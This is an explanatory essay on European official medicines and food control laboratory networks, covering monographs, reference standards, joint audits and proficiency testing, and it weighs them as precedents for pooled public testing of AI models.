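# Official control laboratory networks in medicines and food safety as precedents for pooled AI testing

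## The laboratory networks and the problem they were built to solve

Official control laboratories are public laboratories that check whether products on sale meet legal requirements. European countries run networks of these laboratories for medicines and for food. The medicines laboratories belong to the General European OMCL Network (GEON), where OMCL stands for Official Medicines Control Laboratory. Its members share out testing and accept each other's results. For food, the European Commission appoints EU reference laboratories, which lead on test methods. National reference laboratories pass those methods on to the official laboratories that analyse samples. Governments now face a similar task with artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies build the most capable systems and public bodies want to test them.

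A medicines manufacturer tests every batch before selling it but needs staff and instruments only for its own products, whereas a public laboratory has to deal with the products of every manufacturer in the market. North Macedonia's laboratory has about 27 staff, 13 of them analysts, according to *參加「2024年歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)暨歐盟生物藥品官方批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」*, a report on the network's annual meeting by three officials of Taiwan's medicines regulator, 許, 岳 and 范 (2024). The staff test imports, raw materials, medicines already on the market and products awaiting authorisation, among other work. Large countries struggle too, and France's laboratory said at the same meeting that it was hard to build up its testing of biological medicines, which are made with living cells or organisms, because too many products need monitoring and some of the methods need specially trained staff.

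Duplication made the shortage worse. In EDQM's podcast episode *The OMCL Network*, Michael Wierer, who headed an OMCL in Münster, Germany, before joining the network's secretariat, recalls that the national laboratories once worked "completely separated from each other". His laboratory had a huge list of products to control. Scientists in several countries noticed that many of the same medicines were on sale in neighbouring countries, so a neighbour's result, if they could trust it, would have been as useful as their own.

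### Batches, specifications and two kinds of control

A company needs a marketing authorisation before it can sell a medicine. A regulator grants this licence after assessing the company's dossier on the product. The dossier includes the specification, which lists the tests the product must pass and the limits for each. Keitel explains in *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality* that experts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or a national authority assess the specification, and that it should also comply with the European Pharmacopoeia, Europe's legally binding collection of quality standards for medicines.

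A batch is the quantity a manufacturer makes in one production run and treats as uniform, so that a few samples can represent the whole. If the specification for a tablet allows 95% to 105% of the labelled dose, a measurement of 92% is an out-of-specification result, and someone has to find out whether the batch or the measurement is at fault.

Regulators control quality by inspecting factories and testing products. Inspectors visit a plant and compare its premises, procedures and records with Good Manufacturing Practice, the rules for making medicines consistently. They may find a weakness that would spoil future batches, but they see the plant only on certain days and rely a good deal on the company's own records. A laboratory tests the product itself and does not have to rely on those records, but its result covers only the samples tested and the properties the analyst chose to measure.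 Findings from either method can guide the use of the other. Under the European Commission's *Control Authority Batch Release of Vaccines and Blood Products* (1998), a guideline for national authorities, a critical inspection report or a change of manufacturing site can lead an Official Medicines Control Laboratory (OMCL) to test a vaccine more extensively than usual.

Public laboratories have reason to repeat manufacturers' measurements because their results may differ. 許 and colleagues describe a case involving nitrosamines, a family of impurities that includes a probable human carcinogen. An OMCL had found a high level of one in a medicine's active ingredient and asked the company for its results on the finished product. The company reported a level too low to detect, far from what the OMCL found. In a second case, a company applied to change its specification and submitted data that looked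 acceptable, but an OMCL measured the product and found it over the acceptable limit. A regulator who had read only the companies' figures would have had no reason to investigate further. Neither case proves dishonesty, since laboratories can differ in their methods. The report's remedy is for OMCLs to develop common standards for nitrosamine testing and to exchange data.

### How the medicines network began

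The network grew out of a legal duty to accept other countries' results. In May 1989 the Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 89/342/EEC* (1989), which let a member state require samples from each batch of certain vaccines and similar products for examination in a public laboratory before sale. The power covered live vaccines, products for immunising infants and other groups at risk, products for public immunisation programmes and, for a transitional period, new products. The laboratory had 60 days to complete the examination. But a state could not require an examination for a batch from another member state if an authority elsewhere had already examined the batch and found that it met the specification. A companion directive of the same year dealt with medicines from human blood and plasma.

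The directives therefore obliged a country to rely on foreign laboratories about which it might know very little. 許 and colleagues, summarising a talk on the network's first 30 years, say it was founded in response to this problem. The batch release rules, they write, created a practical need for mutual recognition, and the Commission began working with the secretariat of the European Pharmacopoeia to make it possible. That secretariat later became the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, an international organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU and has more member countries.

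In 1994 the two bodies invited laboratory scientists from the member states to a first meeting in Strasbourg. By Wierer's account in the EDQM podcast, the scientists wanted to learn how the other laboratories worked and to reach the point where each could rely on the others' results. That called for a common quality management system and for secure databases. (The network counts its birthdays from 1994, although Miquel (2025), in *Fight against the counterfeiting of medicinal products in the OMCL Network*, dates only the plan to that year and the actual setting-up to 1995.)

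In an early exercise in 1994, the organisers sent 41 laboratories the same blind sample for an ultraviolet measurement, one of the simpler techniques in a chemistry laboratory. Only 27 returned satisfactory results, according to 許 and colleagues. About a third could not yet give the others a good reason to accept their figures on this test. The network later built a system of shared rules, repeated comparisons and joint audits to address this problem.

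In its 1998 guideline, the European Commission observed that some member states still put batches through older national procedures after another state had released them, although the directives ruled out even a request to see the manufacturer's production records again. It questioned whether these procedures added anything to public health and hinted that they might conflict with the treaty rules on free trade. States could still test the same batch after it had gone on sale, which let them check whether their trust in another state's release was justified. Anyone drafting a similar arrangement should consider this provision.

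For vaccines and blood products, the settled principle is now "1 batch – 1 testing - 1 certificate", as Milne (2025) sums it up in *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*.

### Who belongs, who coordinates and who pays

An OMCL is a public laboratory that tests medicines independently of manufacturers. Each country's medicines control authority nominates one or more laboratories, and Germany has nine with full membership. In March 2025 Miquel counted 68 members from 42 countries. They came from every EU country except Malta, from nine other European countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Ukraine and Türkiye, and from seven countries further away, such as Australia, Canada and Singapore, whose laboratories are associate members. Egypt joined as an associate that July, the EDQM announced. The 2024 list included three laboratories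 in Russia and Belarus whose membership was suspended.

No laboratory in this network ranks above the rest. The EDQM acts as secretariat and coordinates the joint programmes, but it agrees the work programme each year with the national authorities and, for the EMA's products, with the EMA. The EDQM's background page on the network, *OMCL*, describes two levels of collaboration. Audits, comparison exercises, training and general market studies are open to every country that is a member or observer of the European Pharmacopoeia. Batch release and the surveillance of medicines authorised through EU procedures are for countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and, where appropriate, Switzerland. A laboratory in Canberra or Singapore can therefore share methods and have its competence checked without joining the arrangement under which European states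 must accept each other's certificates.

The Commission and the Council of Europe jointly fund the network's activities (EDQM, 2024). The laboratories remain national institutions, and some charge the manufacturer a fee for batch release.

Food control laboratories form a clear hierarchy. Under the articles of the EU's regulation on official controls that begin with *Decision to establish a European Union reference laboratory* (2017), the Commission sets up an EU reference laboratory (EURL) in fields where effective controls depend on the quality and uniformity of test methods and results. It chooses the laboratory through a public selection process. Each member state then designates at least one national reference laboratory (NRL) as the EURL's counterpart, and the NRL coordinates the country's official laboratories in that field. Pesticide residues, for instance, have their own EURLs, NRLs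 and official laboratories. A state without a suitable laboratory may designate one in another member state, and one laboratory may serve several states, so a small country does not have to build expertise in every field.

The EU funds the top of this structure through grants to 44 EURLs and four related reference centres. The grants cover all eligible costs, according to *EU Reference Laboratories for Animal and Plant Health, Food and Feed*, a page from HaDEA, the Commission agency that handles them. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision on the financing of the Programme* (2024) set the 2025 budget at €22.1 million, an average of roughly €460,000 for each laboratory or centre. Member states have to adequately fund their own NRLs.

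OMCLs pool results, so one laboratory does the testing and others don't have to repeat it. The food laboratories mainly pool methods and expertise, and each country still tests its own samples. An AI network could copy either arrangement, but the food model would require much less of its members, because no government would have to base a decision on a foreign laboratory's finding.

### What it would mean to match the AI companies

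An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. A few companies employ many of the people who can run such tests on the most capable models. These companies also control most of the computing power and decide who may examine a model before its release. Several governments have founded AI institutes, some of which have tried joint testing, but the institutes are small by comparison. Under pooled AI testing, public bodies would divide evaluations among themselves and rely on each other's results. Supporters may hope that together these bodies could match the industry's capacity, but matching it can mean at least three things, which differ enormously in cost.

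The most demanding is volume, which means running as many tests as the companies do. The medicines network has never come near this. OMCLs evaluated around 11,900 final batches of human vaccines and blood products in 2023, according to the EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*, part of its annual report. Even though a public laboratory evaluates every batch of these products, it tests only what Keitel calls "a pre-defined set of critical quality parameters" and reviews the manufacturer's documents for the rest. For most other medicines, the laboratories take samples from the market.

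Pooling gives each country access to more results without increasing the total number of tests, because laboratories avoid testing the same products. In 2023, 28 laboratories in the network reported on about 1,300 testing projects for medicines that national regulators had authorised in cooperation with each other. Each laboratory completed about 46 projects on average and could see the others' findings in a shared database. The real gain is smaller than these figures suggest, because not every product is sold in every country.

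Matching could also mean that for every test a company can run, at least one public laboratory can run it too. The medicines network does better on this measure. Miquel reports that it keeps an inventory of what each OMCL can do, so that a laboratory without the right equipment can send its samples to one that has it. For batch release, Milne describes specialised centres, preferably at least two for a given product so that testing continues if one drops out. But the range of tests depends partly on manufacturers, who develop and validate most of the new methods that Milne discusses and supply the OMCLs with written procedures, critical reagents and reference material. Without this cooperation, even a public network with excellent scientists would take much longer to set up the same tests.

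The third meaning is the ability to check a chosen claim in time for the answer to affect a decision. The OMCL that re-measured a company's nitrosamine figure did this without needing the equivalent of the company's whole testing department. Batch release also has a deadline, and the laboratories usually test in parallel with the manufacturer to avoid delaying supply. During the COVID-19 pandemic they had to do this with entirely new vaccines, and the EDQM counted over 1,700 lots released in 2022. A public body can match a company in this sense with a small fraction of the company's resources, but only if it already has the product, a working method and available staff when the question comes up.

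## Writing the shared tests: monographs, reference standards and reference methods

A single laboratory can check a company's claim with a working method, but laboratories in a network also need to measure the same thing. If one laboratory finds 94% of the active substance in a powder and another finds 97%, nobody can tell whether the powder varies or the methods do. Medicines laboratories reduce this problem by sharing written tests and physical samples to compare against. The written tests are in the European Pharmacopoeia, mostly in monographs, which each give the tests and limits for one substance or product. Food laboratories get reference methods from their EURLs, while AI evaluators have no agreed specifications yet.

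### What a monograph contains

Amoxicillin is a widely used antibiotic. The European Pharmacopoeia's *Amoxicillin trihydrate* (7th Edition) covers the powder used in capsules and syrups. "Trihydrate" means each molecule of the drug crystallises with three molecules of water.

An analyst starts with identity. The main test compares the powder's infrared spectrum, a kind of molecular fingerprint, with that of a reference standard, a characterised sample that the EDQM supplies. There is also a simpler pair of identity tests, one of which is to heat a few milligrams in acid with formaldehyde and look for a dark yellow colour. The analyst then checks purity and measures content against these limits:

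| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Acidity (pH) of a solution of fixed strength | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Specific optical rotation (how far the substance turns polarised light) | +290 to +315 |
| Each related impurity | at most 1% |
| N,N-dimethylaniline, a toxic chemical that can remain from manufacture | at most 20 parts per million |
| Water | 11.5% to 14.5% |
| Sulfated ash (mineral residue after burning) | at most 1.0% |
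| Amoxicillin, calculated as if the powder were dry | 95.0% to 102.0% |

The analyst tests for the related impurities using liquid chromatography. A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a packed column, different substances come out at different times, and a detector records a peak for each one. The area of a peak increases with the amount of the substance. To apply the 1% limit, the analyst also injects amoxicillin at one hundredth of the sample's concentration, and no impurity's peak may have a larger area than the peak from this injection.

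The monograph also includes an equipment check. Before testing, the analyst injects a mixture of amoxicillin and cefadroxil, a similar antibiotic, and the column must separate the two peaks by a set amount. A laboratory with a different instrument can therefore find out whether the method is working on it that day.

### How a reference standard turns a signal into a percentage

A peak area means little by itself, because it depends on the lamp, the column and the detector. For the assay, which measures content, the analyst therefore dissolves 30.0 mg of the sample and 30.0 mg of the reference standard in separate 50.0 mL portions of liquid and runs both on the same instrument. The calculation is:

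content of sample = (sample area ÷ standard area) × (standard weight ÷ sample weight) × assigned content of standard

Suppose the EDQM has assigned the standard a content of 86.0% amoxicillin, with most of the rest being water. Equal weights of the standard and the sample give peak areas of 1,000 and 980, so the sample contains 0.980 × 86.0%, or 84.3%, amoxicillin. If 13.0% of the sample is water, its amoxicillin content on a dry basis is 84.3 ÷ 0.870, or 96.9%, and it passes.

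If the EDQM had mistakenly assigned 84.0% to the same vials, the peaks would not change, but the result would fall to 94.6%, and every laboratory using that standard would fail a good powder. Assigning too high a value would be worse for patients. With an assigned value of 88.0%, a powder that really contained 93.5% would come out at 95.7% and pass.

Sending the sample to a second laboratory would not reveal either mistake, because that laboratory would use the same standard. The monograph also requires six injections of the standard to agree closely, but this only catches an unsteady instrument. A shared standard removes many differences between laboratories, but any error in it affects all their results. A network that uses a shared standard therefore needs a check that does not depend on it, such as a different kind of measurement.

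A result even slightly outside the limits fails. Lodi (2016), who headed the EDQM's laboratory, explains in *European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards* that the limits already allow for normal analytical error, so a laboratory may not add a tolerance of its own. He also explains that the assigned values come without a stated uncertainty because the EDQM considers it negligible compared with the width of the limits. In the amoxicillin example, that is reasonable for an error of a tenth of a percentage point but not for one of two points, so the reliability of the test depends on how carefully the EDQM assigns the value.

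EDQM scientists characterise each candidate batch and sometimes ask other laboratories to measure it too. In 2023, 27 OMCLs from 22 countries signed up for such studies, according to the EDQM's *Reference standards*. The European Pharmacopoeia Commission, which also adopts the Pharmacopoeia's texts, then adopts the batch as official. The EDQM retests it every one to five years, depending on its use and stability.

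The catalogue had 3,171 standards in 2023. EDQM's *List of European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards* (2025) prices a 20 mg vial of one of them, a form of the eye medicine timolol, at €79. When Lodi counted the standards, 17% were for assays and 45% for identification. A standard made for identification may have no assigned content value, and EDQM warns users not to assume one. The official paracetamol standard, for example, has no content value for another standard to be traced to, and Lodi uses it to question the commercial "secondary standards" that sellers describe as traceable to official ones.

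### How a monograph becomes law

More than a thousand experts serve on the Pharmacopoeia's groups for 2025–2028, according to EDQM's *Congratulations to appointed Experts and Chairs* (2026). They come from public authorities, companies, universities and elsewhere, and they volunteer their time. A network that had to pay for this work would need a much larger budget.

EDQM's *Elaborate a Monograph Procedure 4* describes how monographs are written for medicines that have a single manufacturer and are usually still under patent. The manufacturer supplies data and material. Experts from licensing authorities, national pharmacopoeias and OMCLs draft the monograph from the specification that regulators have already approved, and a public laboratory tries out the tests. The EDQM publishes the draft in its online journal *Pharmeuropa* for at least three months of public comment. The experts revise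 the draft, sometimes publish it again, and send it to the Commission, which must agree unanimously to adopt it.

An adopted text becomes binding on every producer selling in the 39 states that have ratified the Pharmacopoeia's convention. Pharma Micro Resources' *Pharmeuropa 26.3* (2014) put the time from published draft to legal force at up to two years, and the pace has hardly changed. The Commission adopted 81 texts in November 2025, the EDQM published them in April 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. EDQM's *Ph. Eur. publication schedule evolves to better meet users’ needs* (2025) announced that users would get nine months to prepare after publication instead of six. These times exclude the drafting and laboratory work before the public consultation.

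The Commission can act faster in an emergency. After toxic glycols contaminated medicines in Africa and Asia, it revised the monograph on propylene glycol, a common ingredient of syrups, and put the new test on the EDQM website immediately, according to EDQM's *The European Pharmacopoeia*. Laboratories could start using the test before it became law.

The 11th Edition of the European Pharmacopoeia had 2,469 monographs and 386 general texts when it appeared in 2022, according to the EDQM. The 12th, launched in June 2025, was the first to appear only online. Its last issue, 12.3, took effect in July 2026, after the EDQM had begun the 13th Edition with the April texts. Most of the work is revising existing texts. In 2023 the Commission adopted 192 revised texts, compared with 32 new monographs and five new general chapters.

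### Measuring what nobody can weigh

Analysts can measure amoxicillin by weight, but the weight of a vaccine or clotting factor does not show how well it works. Laboratories measure the potency of such products by their effect on animals, cells or other biological material. Because these effects vary between days and between laboratories, the analyst tests the sample alongside a reference preparation and reports its potency relative to that reference. The result is given in units, which the World Health Organization (WHO) often defines using a physical sample called an International Standard.

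The Biological Standardisation Programme, a joint effort of the Council of Europe and the EU, establishes the European reference preparations. In a typical collaborative study, the organisers divide a large batch of material into identical vials and send some to several laboratories, along with an existing standard. Each laboratory measures the new material against that standard, and the organisers combine the results into one assigned value for everyone to use, so a single laboratory's bias has less influence. Calibrating each new batch against the WHO's standard prevents errors from building up. If the organisers calibrated each batch only against the previous one, and every step came out 2% too high, the fifth replacement would be about 10% too high.

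The programme ran 21 projects in 2023. Twelve of them were to replace reference batches that already existed, since laboratories use up the stock.

Laboratories also need to calculate potency in the same way, and for this the EDQM provides a statistics program, CombiStats. In a common type of assay, the analyst gives increasing doses of the sample and the standard and plots the responses against the logarithm of the dose. If the sample acts like a stronger or weaker dilution of the standard, the two lines are parallel, and the horizontal distance between them gives the relative potency:

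log₁₀(relative potency) = (height of sample line − height of standard line) ÷ slope

If the sample's line is 0.6 response units higher than the standard's and the slope is 20 response units for each tenfold increase in dose, the logarithm of the relative potency is 0.6/20, or 0.03, and the relative potency is about 1.07. If the standard has a potency of 100 units per millilitre, the sample has about 107.

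The program also calculates the uncertainty of the estimate and tests whether the lines are parallel. If they are not, no single ratio describes the sample, and the analyst should not report one. In such a case, two laboratories using their own spreadsheets might get different answers from the same data. In 2023 the EDQM issued 960 CombiStats licences, and laboratories in 34 European countries and 34 others used the program. The EDQM credits it with helping laboratories accept each other's data.

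### A common method or the manufacturer's own

A public laboratory can often choose between a Pharmacopoeia method and the manufacturer's own validated method for the product. The Pharmacopoeia method usually takes less work to adopt. EDQM explains that it is already validated, so users do not have to repeat the validation, although they may have to show that the method works under their own conditions. With one method and one reference standard, a laboratory can compare amoxicillin powder from every supplier without their help.

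The manufacturer's method suits the product because it accounts for a tablet's other ingredients, which might interfere with a method written for the pure substance, and for impurities from the company's own process. It also exists when the product goes on sale, whereas a monograph may be years away. But a laboratory that uses it needs the company's cooperation, and the laboratory and the company will both miss any defect the method cannot detect.

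A shared method can also miss impurities, because the people who write it choose tests for the ones they know about. For many medicines, nitrosamines were not among the known impurities, and the Pharmacopoeia added a general chapter on testing for them only after the contamination was discovered.

Companies may use their own methods even where a monograph exists, provided these lead to the same decision on whether the product complies. In a dispute, however, the Pharmacopoeia's methods are "alone authoritative", according to its general rules, quoted in GMP Compliance's *EDQM revises 5.1.10. Guidelines for using the Test for Bacterial Endotoxins*. This seems a sensible compromise, because companies can improve their tests without waiting for the Commission and everyone knows in advance which method will decide a disagreement.

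The compromise is harder to apply to biological medicines. When a patent expires, other companies can make biosimilars, which closely resemble the original but are not identical to it. Limits based on the original alone might fail a biosimilar that works just as well. *Biotherapeutic products in the European Pharmacopoeia* attributes most of the recent difficulties with these monographs to the arrival of biosimilars and to misunderstandings about a monograph's purpose. GaBI Online's *Updates for European Pharmacopoeia monographs for biotherapeutic products* reports the view that a standard is more robust when it is based on data from several products. But those data can take a long time to arrive. The Commission began a pilot on monoclonal antibodies, a large class of biological medicines, in 2014 and completed it only in July 2025, according to GMP Compliance's *Standardisation of Monoclonal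 Antibodies (mAbs) by the EPC*. Until a monograph exists, a public laboratory has to use the manufacturer's method or develop its own.

### Replacing the horseshoe crab test

Endotoxins are fragments of certain bacteria that can cause fever or shock when they enter the blood, even if the bacteria are dead. Laboratories once tested for fever-causing contamination by injecting rabbits and taking their temperature. For endotoxins, they later switched to an extract of horseshoe crab blood cells that clots when endotoxin is present. Collectors return the crabs to the sea after bleeding them, but an estimated 8% to 15% die, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Alternative Tests for Animal Welfare*. The institute, Germany's agency for vaccines and biological medicines, also expects demand for the extract to outgrow the supply.

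Recombinant Factor C (rFC) is a manufactured version of the protein in crab blood that detects endotoxin. According to the trade magazine APR (2022), the Pharmacopoeia's experts began discussing it in 2006 and needed more than a decade to collect enough data. In 2021 a separate chapter on rFC took effect, but a laboratory that wanted to replace the crab test in a monograph still had to treat rFC as an alternative method and justify the change. In November 2025 the Commission adopted rFC as one of seven official methods in the main endotoxin chapter. The EDQM published that chapter in April 2026, and from January 2027 users will need to do only the preparatory checks it describes. That will be two decades after the first discussions, though the formal steps from published draft to legal force will have taken only 21 months.

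Laboratories calibrate their endotoxin standards to the same WHO International Standard whichever method they use, so the Commission could add rFC without changing the unit of measurement or rewriting the endotoxin limit for every product. Removing the rabbit test took more work, because the Commission had to revise 59 texts that mentioned it. The Commission committed to the removal in 2021, and the test disappeared from the Pharmacopoeia on 1 January 2026.

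The European, Japanese and US pharmacopoeias share a common endotoxin text, but only the European version includes rFC, according to the Pharmacopoeial Discussion Group's *Bacterial Endotoxins Test* (2026). The US pharmacopoeia covers recombinant reagents in a separate chapter. Under the common text, a crab-based clotting test still settles disputes unless the product's monograph names another method. Some companies sell a newer reagent that reproduces more of the crab's clotting reaction. The Commission has not yet made it an official method and is encouraging companies to collect data on it, as it once did for rFC.

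## Making one laboratory's result acceptable to another

Two laboratories can follow the same monograph, use the same reference standard and still disagree, perhaps because one has a drifting balance or an analyst who misreads a step. A regulator who receives a result from abroad cannot see such errors. The network therefore checks its laboratories before they rely on each other's results. Auditors examine how each laboratory works, and the EDQM sends the laboratories identical samples to see how close their results come to the correct value.

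Both checks rest on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) is the association of the national bodies that accredit laboratories. In a joint communication with the EDQM, EA (2023) states that OMCLs must commit to a quality management system based on this standard before they can accept each other's results.

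### ISO/IEC 17025 in a working laboratory

The standard covers laboratories that test concrete as well as those that test vaccines, so it contains little about any particular test. It requires a laboratory to train its staff for each task, calibrate its instruments, show that its methods work and keep records that make reported figures traceable to the raw data. The laboratory must also protect its impartiality and deal with mistakes in a documented way.

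Routine record-keeping can expose errors that nobody would notice from day to day. Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines authority, analyses about 800 batches a year of immunoglobulins, which are antibody products made from blood. When its laboratory plotted the total protein it had measured in control samples from 2018 to 2024, the results rose and fell with the seasons, possibly because of humidity in the laboratory. Swissmedic developed a replacement method based on one that Italy's OMCL had published, and has used it since January 2025. Two officials of Taiwan's medicines regulator, 鄧 and 侯 (2025), described the case in *赴挪威參加「歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)年會暨歐盟生物藥品批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」* after attending the network's 2025 meeting.

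OMCLs also need their own rules. Outside batch release, they rarely have a fixed routine, as EDQM's *Preface and Notes for Use of OMCL QMS Documents* (2023) explains. They switch between methods and products from day to day, often have little sample, and sometimes must identify an unknown substance. Experts from the laboratories have therefore written guidelines for tasks such as checking a chromatograph or confirming an out-of-specification result. The guidelines are not legally binding, but a laboratory that departs from one needs a sound justification, according to the EDQM.

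### A mutual joint audit, step by step

In a mutual joint audit, experts from other OMCLs examine a laboratory under EDQM rules. The network also runs mutual joint visits, which help a laboratory build or improve its quality system. 許 and colleagues report that the network began trying out visits in 1997 and audits in 2000.

A member asks the EDQM for an audit, but when a new laboratory applies to join the network, an advisory group of eight members can ask the EDQM to audit it first. Egypt's biological laboratory was audited in February 2025, and the network was still considering its application that May. Each laboratory has to qualify separately, so Singapore's biologics laboratory had to apply even though the country's pharmaceutical laboratory already belonged.

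The audit team usually consists of a coordinator from the EDQM, who is also an auditor, and several auditors from other OMCLs. The number of auditors depends on how much they have to cover. Software now screens candidate auditors, which 许 and colleagues say has made the selection more transparent.

*Scope.* Austria's OMCL has two sites in Vienna, one for chemical medicines and one for biological ones. The OMCL Network's *Final Scope of Assessment of MJA 09/24*, for the laboratory's latest audit, lists almost a hundred entries, from melting points to the potency of a dengue vaccine. Another country can infer less from the audit about tests that aren't on the list. For endotoxins, the list includes a clotting test, which uses horseshoe crab blood, but not the test that uses rFC, a manufactured alternative. An rFC result from Vienna might be good, but this audit would be only indirect evidence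 of that. The auditors also cannot watch a hundred tests in a few days, and they now choose what to examine according to risk.

The site visit for the Austrian audit took place on 3–5 December 2024. In the EDQM's usual three-day schedule, the auditors hold an opening meeting and then spend two days examining the quality system and the technical work in parallel. On the third day they compile their findings, draft the report and present it at a closing meeting.

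A non-conformity is a departure from the requirements, such as an overdue calibration. The laboratory receives a form for each non-conformity within a week of the audit and then has four weeks to propose a remedy. Once the auditors approve the remedies, the laboratory should normally carry them out within eight months.

The EDQM issues its certificate, an attestation, only after the laboratory has completed all the remedies. Austria's laboratory received the EDQM's *OMCL Network Quality Management System Attestation* (2025) on 17 June, just over six months after the audit. It refers to the audit report and a follow-up report. The attestation covers the laboratory's quality system, not individual results.

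*Reassessment.* An attestation lasts about four years, and then the process starts again. Austria's audits have become more frequent:

| Austrian audit | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|
| 11–14 December 2007 | |
| 4–7 December 2012 | 5 years |
| 5–7 September 2017 | 4 years 9 months |
| 17–21 May 2021 | 3 years 8 months |
| 3–5 December 2024 | 3 years 6 months |

The 2021 audit was probably remote, since the network turned to remote audits during the pandemic and resumed visits only in June 2022.

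The network had carried out 239 audits and 52 visits by the end of 2023, according to EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines*. It carried out 16 audits that year, and at that rate it could audit 64 laboratories, close to its whole membership, in four years. The serial numbers on attestations roughly indicate the pace since then. Austria's is number 206, and the EDQM's *OMCL Network Quality Management System Attestation* (2025) for the Czech laboratory, issued that November, is number 218.

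### Why many laboratories also have national accreditation

An OMCL can also prove its competence through its country's accreditation body, which assesses laboratories of every kind. The network accepts either route, and many OMCLs use both.

| | National accreditation | Mutual joint audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the laboratory | Assessors chosen by the national accreditation body | An EDQM coordinator and auditors from other OMCLs |
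| Main requirements | ISO/IEC 17025; assessors may also apply the network's guidelines | ISO/IEC 17025, the network's guidelines and the European Pharmacopoeia |
| Outcome | Accreditation certificate | EDQM attestation |
| Enough for the OMCL network | Yes | Yes |
| Enough for full WHO recognition | No | Yes |

Peer auditors know the work better than national accreditors do. 許 and colleagues describe accreditation assessors who questioned why an OMCL had not fully validated a Pharmacopoeia method, although users of these methods are not required to. The laboratory settled the matter by explaining how a monograph is made. But a national accreditor, as an outsider, has less reason to protect the network's reputation.

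Two full examinations also disrupt a laboratory's work twice. The EDQM and EA have had a cooperation agreement since 2013 and encourage joint audits when laboratories propose them. Each body remains solely responsible for its own decision and certificate, but the two try to agree on one list of documents, one set of findings and, if possible, one report. If their deadlines for remedies differ, the stricter one should apply. The accreditor can also recognise the EDQM's auditors as qualified experts and send a smaller team. Denmark's OMCL, accredited since 1995, received its first EDQM attestation in 2011 and combined the two examinations in 2023, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026).

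Whether accreditation alone should be enough is now disputed. The WHO keeps a list of medicines regulators whose work other countries can rely on, and in 2024 it added the European regulatory network, which covers 30 countries. At the 2025 meeting, the secretariat of a benchmarking programme for European agencies told the OMCLs that the WHO did not consider national accreditation sufficient for full recognition. 鄧 and 侯 report that 17 of the 51 OMCLs in the EU and the wider European Economic Area had regular accreditation but no valid attestation.

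One proposal called for every OMCL to undergo at least one joint audit. Some laboratories objected that accreditors already assess their quality systems and that the network's own policy treats accreditation and joint audits as equivalent. The secretariat agreed to pass their concerns to the WHO. Anyone designing a network with two routes to membership should ask early whether the outside organisations whose recognition it needs will accept both.

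### Scoring laboratories on the same sample

An audit can show that a laboratory is well run without showing whether its measurements are right. To check the measurements, an organiser runs a proficiency test, sending uniform, stable samples to many laboratories and comparing the results they report. The EDQM runs these tests for OMCLs free of charge and lets other laboratories take part for a fee. Eurachem's *Selection, Use and Interpretation of Proficiency Testing (PT) Schemes* explains that laboratories need to join suitable tests to gain accreditation.

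The usual score is

z = (x − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation for the test

where x is the laboratory's result and the assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. The standard deviation sets how much scatter the organiser regards as normal for this test. Eurachem's *How can proficiency testing help my laboratory?* gives the usual cut-offs, which ignore the sign of the score:

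| Size of z | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Satisfactory |
| Between 2 and 3 | Questionable (a warning signal) |
| 3 or more | Unsatisfactory (an action signal) |

Suppose the assigned value is 100.0%, the standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points and a laboratory reports 98.2%. Its score is (98.2 − 100.0) ÷ 0.8, or −2.25, which is questionable. The rating depends heavily on the standard deviation the organiser chooses. At 1.2 points, the same result would score −1.5 and pass, and at 0.6 it would score −3.0 and fail.

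The low score may be due to chance. If a sound laboratory's results scatter normally around the assigned value with that standard deviation, about one in 22 will score beyond 2 in either direction and about one in 370 beyond 3. Such a laboratory would score below −2 twice in a row only about once in 2,000 pairs of tests, so chance would be an implausible explanation for a second low score. A laboratory with a constant error of this size, reading 1.8 percentage points low, would report 94.7% for an amoxicillin powder that contained 96.5% and wrongly fail it against the 95.0% limit.

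After a questionable score, the laboratory should check its calculations and records and look for drift in its earlier scores. An unsatisfactory score calls for a full investigation. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to prevent incorrect results from being reported and, when its work has gone wrong, to consider the effect on earlier results. The laboratory may have to stop using the method, find and correct the cause, and warn anyone who relied on a doubtful report. A new measurement should then show that the correction worked. In 2025 Denmark's biological laboratory got an out-of-specification result in a comparison on particulate contamination, handled it as a deviation from its quality system and got an acceptable result during the follow-up. Its network proficiency tests that year were all satisfactory.

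The EDQM had run 244 proficiency tests by May 2024, 135 on chemical methods and 109 on biological ones. Results in recent biological tests vary a good deal, according to 許 and colleagues and 鄧 and 侯:

| Test | Satisfactory results |
|---|---|
| Genetic test for hepatitis C virus, 2024 | 23 of 24 |
| Genetic test for parvovirus B19, 2024 | 21 of 23 |
| Total protein in immunoglobulins, 2024 | 17 of 21 |
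| Prekallikrein activator (an impurity that can lower blood pressure) in albumin, 2024 | 20 of 27 |
| Influenza vaccine potency, 2023 | 8 of 15, or 12 if slightly greater scatter is allowed |

In the prekallikrein test, 14 of the 18 OMCLs performed satisfactorily, only slightly better than the whole group, which included other laboratories. One possible reason is that incubation times ranged from 10 to 60 minutes, and only two-thirds of participants used the 10 minutes given in the Pharmacopoeia. A regulator who wants to rely on a foreign result should therefore look at how laboratories perform on that particular test, which is stronger evidence than membership of a respected network.

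These tests can miss shared errors when the organiser calculates the assigned value from the participants' own results. In a 2025 exercise on unknown tablets, for example, the Danish laboratory's measurement of the drug content was satisfactory because it fell within 10% of the consensus value. If most participants had made the same error, the consensus value would have been wrong too, and a laboratory with the right answer might have looked wrong.

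### What mutual recognition covers

The network's written rule on this is Annex 7 to its terms of reference, "Mutual Recognition of Test Results". The heads of Europe's national medicines agencies had already endorsed principles on the subject in October 2009, and the OMCLs discussed how to put them into practice at their meeting in May 2010. According to HMA's *Working Group on Product Testing (WGPT)*, the agencies wanted more countries to save resources on testing medicines that several states had authorised together.

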